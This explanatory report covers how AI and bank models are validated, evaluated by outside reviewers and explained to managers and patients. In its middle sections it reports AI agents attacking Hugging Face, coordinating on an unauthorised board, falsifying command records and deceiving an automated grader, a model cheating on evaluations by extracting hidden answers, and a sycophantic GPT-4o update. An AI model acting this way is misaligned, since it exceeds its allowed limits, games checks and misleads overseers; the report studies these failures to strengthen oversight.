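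Many of the engineers release a new version to a small share of users and increase the share in stages. At each stage they consult people such as product managers and domain experts, and someone decides whether to continue. Releasing in stages limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed, and gives the engineers real inputs they can add to their tests. Many of them keep several sets of test data up to date, partly to cover important groups of users.

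A staged release shows how a model behaves but may not show whether its predictions are right. A bank that approves a loan may wait years to find out whether the customer repays it, and several engineers described similar delays. Meanwhile, companies often retrain models on new data at regular intervals, so an explanation that was accurate when written may describe a version no longer in use a few months later.

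After release, engineers take turns being on call. Automatic alerts warn them about unusual data, and fixed rules block some wrong outputs. But engineers who receive too many alerts tire of them, and the researchers list muting alerts among the bad habits they heard about.

The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 18 people are too few to show how common each practice is. Companies could measure the success of many of the models the interviewees discussed with a number, such as clicks on an advertisement, but it is harder to find a number that measures whether a chatbot treats people well.

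### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update passed the company's checks.

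Before a release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions and ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its release checks. The new version generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Given these results, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease.

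The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

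OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's account describes no experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time and retrained the model, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

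If this explanation is correct, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault, because it also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures. A model trained to give agreeable answers will earn more thumbs-up ratings, and the test will record this as an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check, since they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, and with their own sense of how the model should behave.

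OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a fault is a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

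The testers were right this time, but the company does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If a tester feels uneasy about every new version, blocking releases on that basis would stop good updates along with bad ones. When a warning is vague, it might be more useful to ask the tester for examples and look for a pattern. A few conversations in which a user proposed a reckless plan could have turned "slightly off" into a claim others could check.

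### What METR read after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

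The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, which would cover how the behaviour arose, could take weeks or months.

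The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and full reasoning text. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could make the agents look more uniformly set on attacking than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, though METR already had some of these transcripts.

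To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The gaps arose partly because some agents' working environments had reset and erased recent records.

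In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Every case that METR found was a small and obvious experiment, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the automated grader of their tasks. But METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases, since a successful forgery would be hard to see.

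Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them all. They delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

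The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One attacking agent had described a malicious change in harmless terms, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

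### How METR inferred a motive

METR concludes that the agents' main aim was to learn how the grader of their tasks worked, and that they were less interested in stealing answers. Part of the evidence comes from AI analysts that read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents did, and recorded every reason each agent seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
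|---|---|
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack in its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, so the average agent had more than three reasons. The first two rows are too close to show which mattered more. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The agents that joined at the busiest time may have had different reasons from the few that started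 the attack.

The agents' situation provides better support for METR's conclusion. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way, and they had already found another way to work out the final answers. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Information about the grader might have helped them avoid that rejection, which a stolen answer would not have done.

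The agents' reasoning text also fits this account. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the grader, apparently assuming that it would not read their reasoning. They also often acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". These remarks are strong evidence that the agents had information about the limits of their task, but weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour, because readers cannot reliably tell which part of a reasoning text led to the next.

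An experiment like those of Karvonen and colleagues could have tested the motive more directly. If the agents attacked because they feared a strict grader, then agents that knew how the grading really worked should have been less likely to attack. But METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The investigators had to rely on what the agents had written and done.

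METR's AI analysts found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people rather than from automated checks, though METR says that stronger examples may exist. In the whole collection, between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none tried. The search could have missed cases, but a few more would not change the overall pattern.

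The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand, although they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI. Outside readers see even less of the evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Many of the other passages are paraphrases, which readers cannot check against the originals.

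## Independent validation and the right to challenge developers

Some expert testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Developers often test their own models carefully, but they may test a model with the same assumptions they built into it, and they usually want it to pass. Independent validation brings in a second person, who needs the skill and information to find faults and enough standing to say no. US bank regulators describe this role in detail in guidance that covers models like the one that refused the loan applicant.

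### Effective challenge in banking

In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7. It identifies two main sources of model risk. A model may contain basic errors, or people may misuse a sound model or misunderstand its limits. A bank employee who tells the refused applicant that any cut in card use will help could be misreading a model that works as designed.

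The guidance is built around "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A fault gets corrected only if the validator finds it, is willing to report it and can make someone act:

share of faults corrected = share found × share reported × share acted on

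In a hypothetical case where each share is 90%, the bank corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the faults. If managers act on only 20% of the reports, that falls to 16%, and even a validator who found every fault would raise it to just 18%. Hiring better experts therefore does little if managers ignore most of their reports.

Under the 2011 guidance, validators were generally supposed to be staff who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically and made further checks. Banks were expected to review every model, including those bought from other companies, at least once a year.

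Validation had three core elements. One was evaluating conceptual soundness, in which the validator examined the model's design and the evidence for its methods and input variables. For the loan model with a threshold, the validator would ask what evidence supports a sudden jump in the score at 30% card use.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended when customers, products or markets change. A bank that developed its model on salaried employees would need new evidence before using it for self-employed people. The validator can also compare the model's scores with those of an alternative model.

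Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the bank approves 1,000 loans and expects 5% of the borrowers, or 50 people, to default within two years, but 80 do. If borrowers default independently of each other, the typical size of a chance variation (the standard deviation) is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 defaults.

The extra 30 defaults are more than four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. But a recession can make many borrowers default together, so the validator has to judge whether the model was wrong or the economy changed. The Federal Reserve also warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. Banks were to decide in advance which results were unacceptable, which makes it harder for a developer to argue afterwards that 80 defaults are fine.

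This comparison covers only people who got a loan. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers could pass.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three elements of validation but gives banks much more freedom to decide how to carry them out.

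| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, according to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion |
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Validators | Generally staff with no role in building or using the model | No set arrangement; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
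| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The new guidance still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own), so it applies to a large bank's loan model but not to a chatbot that explains refusals to customers. The regulators excluded generative and agentic systems because they are new and changing quickly, and expect a bank's general risk controls to cover them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the OCC announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems.

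Under the new guidance, when a model's theory is hard to examine, validators can assess its conceptual soundness with "interpretability measures" or by comparing it with other models. This is practical for a neural network, but a SHAP chart alone would be weak evidence, because the refused applicant's chart could not show whether the loan model was linear or had a threshold.

SR 26-2 also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a bank rejects a creditworthy applicant because of a model, the bank may lose a little interest while the applicant loses the chance to buy a home, so the bank's losses are a poor measure of the harm. Other laws still protect applicants. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

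### The case for and against looser independence

According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that banks were applying the old guidance more rigidly than regulators had intended. This was a particular problem for small community banks. Banks had invested heavily in regular validation cycles, documentation and separate organisational structures.

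A small bank may have only one or two people who understand its credit model. If someone from another department validates the model without understanding it, the validation is independent but not much of a check. Competence is also hard to find, as most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed faults that the researchers had planted. A close colleague of the developer who knows the model well may find more faults than an outsider would.

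The main argument against loosening the guidance on independence is that outsiders can check independence more easily than rigour. An examiner can quickly see that a validator reports to the head of lending, but may have to repeat much of the validation to learn whether it was rigorous. Orrick notes that the old guidance covered separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. The new guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but leaves most of the arrangements to the bank.

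People who gain from a model's output have a reason to interfere with it. Lecture slides by Osterrieder cite the "London Whale" affair, in which traders modified a risk model to reduce the risk it reported. But this happened in 2012, when the old, stricter guidance was already in force, so it is better evidence of the danger than of the guidance's ability to prevent it.

The regulators cite their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. They give no figures on how many faults validators found under the old arrangements, so it is hard to say how much protection banks will lose. Relaxing the structure seems reasonable for a model that few decisions depend on. It is riskier for a loan model whose approval would earn someone a bonus, because a validator's skill does not help if they have a reason to keep quiet.

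### NIST's measures for explanation and validation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for AI risks that applies to any industry and covers generative AI. Its companion guide, *Measure*, addresses explanation and validation together. Under item 2.9, an organisation should explain, validate and document its model, and interpret the output in the context where people will use it. Under item 4.2, domain experts and other people involved with the system should help determine whether it performs consistently as intended.

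For Measure 2.9, NIST suggests asking users and affected people before release whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Their answers would show only whether the explanations are plausible, but NIST also suggests testing explanations for fidelity (faithfulness) and consistency.

One suggestion for 4.2 is to record how often people override the system. A low rate could mean the system is usually right or people accept its mistakes. The Italian clinicians who reviewed COVID-19 predictions, for instance, accepted most of the wrong ones. An organisation therefore has to compare overrides with the correct answers, which may require the domain experts to review cases again without seeing the model's output.

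NIST also recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and checking that they have enough independence and resources. This is similar to "effective challenge" in banking, and NIST's guide still lists SR 11-7 among its references.

These measures may soon change. In mid-2026, NIST stated on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it was revising the 2023 version, and it plans to update the companion guide afterwards. In August, it also published a draft on testing and validation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is open for comment until 6 October.

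### When the scoring rule decides the result

An independent validator still has to make choices that can change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later helped it to read the Hugging Face transcripts. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of this form to the model's successes and failures:

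chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This made the evaluation difficult because METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

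| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If β were 1, the model's chance of completing a 20-hour task would be 36%, 78% and 93% under these horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate is roughly level with that for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and below that for Claude Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore look like an ordinary new model or a huge advance, depending on the scoring rule.

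Each rule is defensible. A company that wants to use a model for honest work would count a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not done the task. But the model might still have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule may underestimate its abilities. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming skill when it may only have shown skill at finding answers. Leaving out these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

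METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence, and a reader who saw only a time horizon would not know that.

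METR found the openness of the model's cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR would then need other evidence to tell whether the model was safer or better at hiding its misbehaviour, which it says a traditional pre-release test cannot provide. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

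### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for access. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with an employee's level of access.

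In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The following month, METR became the first external evaluator to receive access under Anthropic's own scheme, and in November OpenAI agreed more limited terms with four organisations. The table compares some of these arrangements with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

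| Arrangement | What reviewers may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its full reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to questions | A report that OpenAI had to review and approve |
| Anthropic, first tier | Information for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Findings without approval, apart from redactions |
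| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second tier |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, apart from redactions and some staff statements |

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions because of that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

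Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says they also need sufficient access and freedom to publish. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

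Earlier reviews by METR show how readers can benefit from an outside review of redacted text without seeing that text themselves. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In both reviews, METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

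Companies have some reason to limit access, since a leak could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that this conflict had led to disputes, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

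Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority, while METR was chosen by Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They could still investigate a few important questions well, as long as they chose the questions themselves and said what they left out.

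Financial ties are another threat to independence. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such ties. An evaluator that might lose other business with the developer has much the same conflict of interest as a bank validator whose pay depends on the model being approved.

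OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The assessors receive what OpenAI considers necessary for each evaluation. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work.

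All of these arrangements are voluntary. So are the practices that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October for preventing and handling incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that these practices include using independent external auditors. Evaluators therefore depend largely on publication for their influence, so the rules on what they may publish are especially important.

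Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how those rules can limit what the public learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, and Apollo finds no document to support this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

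## How findings are passed on to managers, the public and patients

Most people who rely on a finding about a model never see the evidence for it. A data scientist puts the finding on a slide, a manager presents it to another department, and a doctor may summarise it for a patient in one sentence. At each step, someone shortens the finding for a listener who knows less about the model, and must decide which details that listener doesn't need.

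### Carrying a result up the chain

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that much of the practitioners' interpretability work was communication between people. They compared their own idea of how a model worked with those of domain experts and future users. They also used explanations to win the trust of other departments. One data scientist gave plots to the internal groups that oversaw his work, such as the legal and compliance teams, so they could "carry that up the chain". As these groups grew more comfortable, his team gained more freedom over which types of model it could use and how closely it had to monitor them.

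Trusting the plots saves everyone time if they deserve it, because a compliance team cannot repeat all the analysis. But in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who saw scrambled charts were just as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the real ones. An auditor who passes on a convincing chart may therefore add their approval to it without having been able to check it. One designer told Hong and colleagues that people who see others trusting AI tend to build on that trust, which produces "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". A few interviewees implied that simply being given an explanation reassured people, because it looked like a sign of care.

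Practitioners also select what to pass on. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 input variables and wanted to see the five things they always look at. Her team needed several discussions to settle on a set that the doctors found relevant and could act on. Another interviewee had noticed that the top variables in a ranking are usually obvious, while the fifth or sixth may reveal something new. A list of only what doctors already use is easier to act on, but it leaves out the entries most likely to expose a fault. For example, a model might rely on which hospital's scanner produced an image, a variable no doctor would have asked to see.

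One team found something short to say that was also true of every case. It built its models so that certain variables could push the output in only one direction. For a variable x, with everything else unchanged, the model f had to satisfy

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

The team could then promise users that a higher grade average or law-school test score would never count against anyone, even on inputs nobody has tried. Users still wouldn't know whether a particular improvement would raise their score. In both versions of the loan model, the linear one and the one with a threshold, using less of the card limit never lowers the score, but going from 80% to 60% raises it only in the linear one.

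Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so these accounts of how well people understood the explanations come mostly from those who gave them.

### What managers heard about two models

In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) observed such conversations as they happened. One of the researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and they drew on notes from meetings and more than 50 interviews.

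In one project, the data scientists tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary were about to cancel its services. Their two models had an "accuracy" of about 20% and 30%, by which they meant the share of flagged customers who did cancel (statisticians call this precision). A business analyst at the subsidiary had expected 80% or 90% and said his expectations were "shattered".

The figures did not improve, but the data scientists gradually became less disappointed with them. They argued that human behaviour is very hard to predict and that some correct predictions were better than none. They also stopped labelling each customer as likely or unlikely to cancel and instead supplied a list of customers ranked by their probability of cancelling, which the director of data science said would "deemphasize the 30%".

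A ranked list is useful to a manager whose staff can call 100 customers, because it shows which 100 to call. But the team compared its models with having no correct predictions at all, and even a random list would include some customers who will leave. A list on which 30% of customers cancel is six times as good as a random one if 5% of all customers cancel, but only 1.2 times as good, and hardly worth making, if 25% do. A manager needs this comparison to judge the model, as well as the ranking and the 30% figure.

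The single figure also hid a disagreement about what the model was for. The subsidiary's technology chief wanted a list that included nearly everyone who was about to leave, even if it included many others. He spoke of 2,700 customers contacted each month, of whom perhaps 500 might leave. The data scientists had instead tuned their models to avoid flagging customers who would stay. With his numbers and two invented models, the difference looks like this:

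| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 1,500 | 200 |
| Flagged customers who leave | 475 | 120 |
| Precision (share of flagged customers who leave) | 32% | 60% |
| Recall (share of leavers who are flagged) | 95% | 24% |
| Specificity (share of stayers who are not flagged) | 53% | 96% |

The long list is what the technology chief asked for, but it scores about half as high as the short list on the figure that the data scientists reported as accuracy. Most people would take accuracy to mean the share of all predictions that are correct. On that measure the short list scores 83%, and a model that flagged nobody would score 81%. Someone who tells the next manager only that "the accuracy is 30%" leaves out what the 30% measures.

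When the data scientists presented their results, the subsidiary's two analysts called them "useful" within minutes. According to Passi and Jackson, the analysts judged the results solely by a list of the models' most important variables. When the director asked whether the list matched their gut feeling, one of them replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." The analysts had not inspected any customer accounts, and performance figures came up only once in the hour-long meeting.

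The other analyst asked why a variable that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted who would leave. That can happen, but if people treat a match with intuition as support for the model and credit any mismatch to the business's good work, the comparison can never count against the model. The analysts did agree to a pilot, which could produce evidence against it. More generally, the researchers saw staff break down disappointing numbers and put them in context, but often take good numbers at face value.

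A second project shows how a finding can change before anyone presents it. Another subsidiary sold lenders and car dealers the details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted a loan, and it wanted to predict whom the lenders would approve. Business staff believed that people with a credit score above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so the data scientist set out to predict whether a person's score was above 500 instead. He had scores for only about 100,000 of a million people, and only as ranges. One range, 476 to 525, included scores on both sides of the cut-off, so he deleted everyone in it. After that, 76% of the people his model placed above 500 were actually above it.

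The 76% is therefore a result for an easier question than the original one, because it excludes the people closest to the dividing line. If, in real use, a fifth of the people the model places above 500 came from the deleted range, and the model was right about half of them, the figure would fall to 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 50 = 71%. It would still apply only to credit scores, not to lenders' decisions.

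The business team received slides with the numbers and the name of the technique. Its project manager said the implied question was "do you like these numbers?" The data scientist tried to explain the formulas, but this overwhelmed the team, who mostly wanted to know why the model made particular decisions. He could not tell them, because the model was a neural network, and he considered the question "not that important".

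His director proposed that the business team trust the model at first and verify it in a pilot, so that results would make up for the missing explanation. Passi and Jackson several times saw data scientists stress how well a model worked when they could not explain it. This is reasonable if someone tests the results. A pilot would have been better evidence than a story about why the model behaved as it did, which the analysts in the other project had readily accepted, but the business team did not trust the model enough to run one.

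The study covers one company and was done before today's language models. Business staff were reluctant to criticise the data science team in front of a researcher who belonged to it, so the conflicts between the two groups may have been sharper than they appeared.

### What subject experts need besides a score

In *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company about what such a presentation should contain. All of them had worked with models that predict a quantity. The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times, and the median expert 3.5 times. One expert said colleagues were sceptical of scores because nobody explained where they came from or what the best and worst possible values were.

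A common metric for such models is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual values:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |actual − predicted|

One expert in the study discussed a model that predicts whether water is safe to drink. Suppose a model estimates a contaminant whose safe limit is 10 units, and its mean absolute error over 100 samples is 1. It might be wrong by 1 unit every time, or by 0.5 units in 99 samples and 50.5 in the last, because (99 × 0.5 + 50.5) / 100 is also 1. In the second case, the model could classify heavily polluted water as safe. The expert wanted to know a model's limits before using it because "there's a human being at the end of it".

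All six experts considered it essential to know when a model might fail to meet their needs. They also wanted to see it compared with the method they already used. A model that is off by 1 unit is no improvement if the existing test is off by 0.4. The experts asked for worked examples too, and one said that even a strange, invented story would do if it showed how the model would turn information into a prediction. Five of the six preferred an interactive presentation, and one wanted to enter her own values, which would let an expert check a suspicion immediately. However, a data scientist complained that demonstrations led people to ask about colours and labels and forget about the data.

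Experts who do not follow a presentation may not admit it. One expert said that people are often "too embarrassed to say, I don't get what you're talking about". A data scientist at the same company put her definitions of technical terms at the end of her slides, to show only if someone asked. The people who most need those definitions are probably the least likely to ask, so the presenter may mistake their silence for understanding.

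Suh and colleagues turned these findings into advice, such as comparing a model with current practice and pointing out its largest errors with a likely reason for each. When they presented a model this way to subject experts, the experts felt more comfortable asking questions and better able to judge its strengths and weaknesses. This is encouraging, but the experts were judging their own understanding, and they could have felt just as able after a clear presentation that left out the polluted sample.

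### Model cards and system cards

Many readers outside the company have to rely on a document written by the developer. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format for this in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card states who built a model, what it is for and which uses are out of scope. It also describes the training and test data, reports performance for different groups of people, and ends with ethical concerns and other warnings. A card for the loan model might give error rates by age group and warn that the bank had tested the model only on salaried employees.

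A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for major language models, in which they typically report tests for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour such as deception, and explain how they responded to the results. Some cards are well over a hundred pages long, so most people will learn about the findings from a news report or a summary, which shortens them again. For example, a summary that quoted only one of METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would hide how much the result depended on how cheating was scored.

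Developers often leave model cards incomplete in the sections that matter most to the experts in the pharmaceutical study. In a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those filled in least often.

Counting the completed sections of a model card shows whether information is available, but not whether readers understand it. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask people a question such as whether a loan model suits self-employed applicants, then compare the answers of those who had read the model's card with the answers of those who had not. Research on what patients learn about medical AI has the same gap, because it mostly measures trust rather than understanding.

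### When a doctor mentions the AI

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in Germany with 489 and 570 people. Each participant imagined being the patient in four visits to an eye doctor. Depending on the group, the doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted parts of the eye images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. In the second experiment, the doctor looked at the AI's output either together with the images or only after making an independent assessment.

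The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

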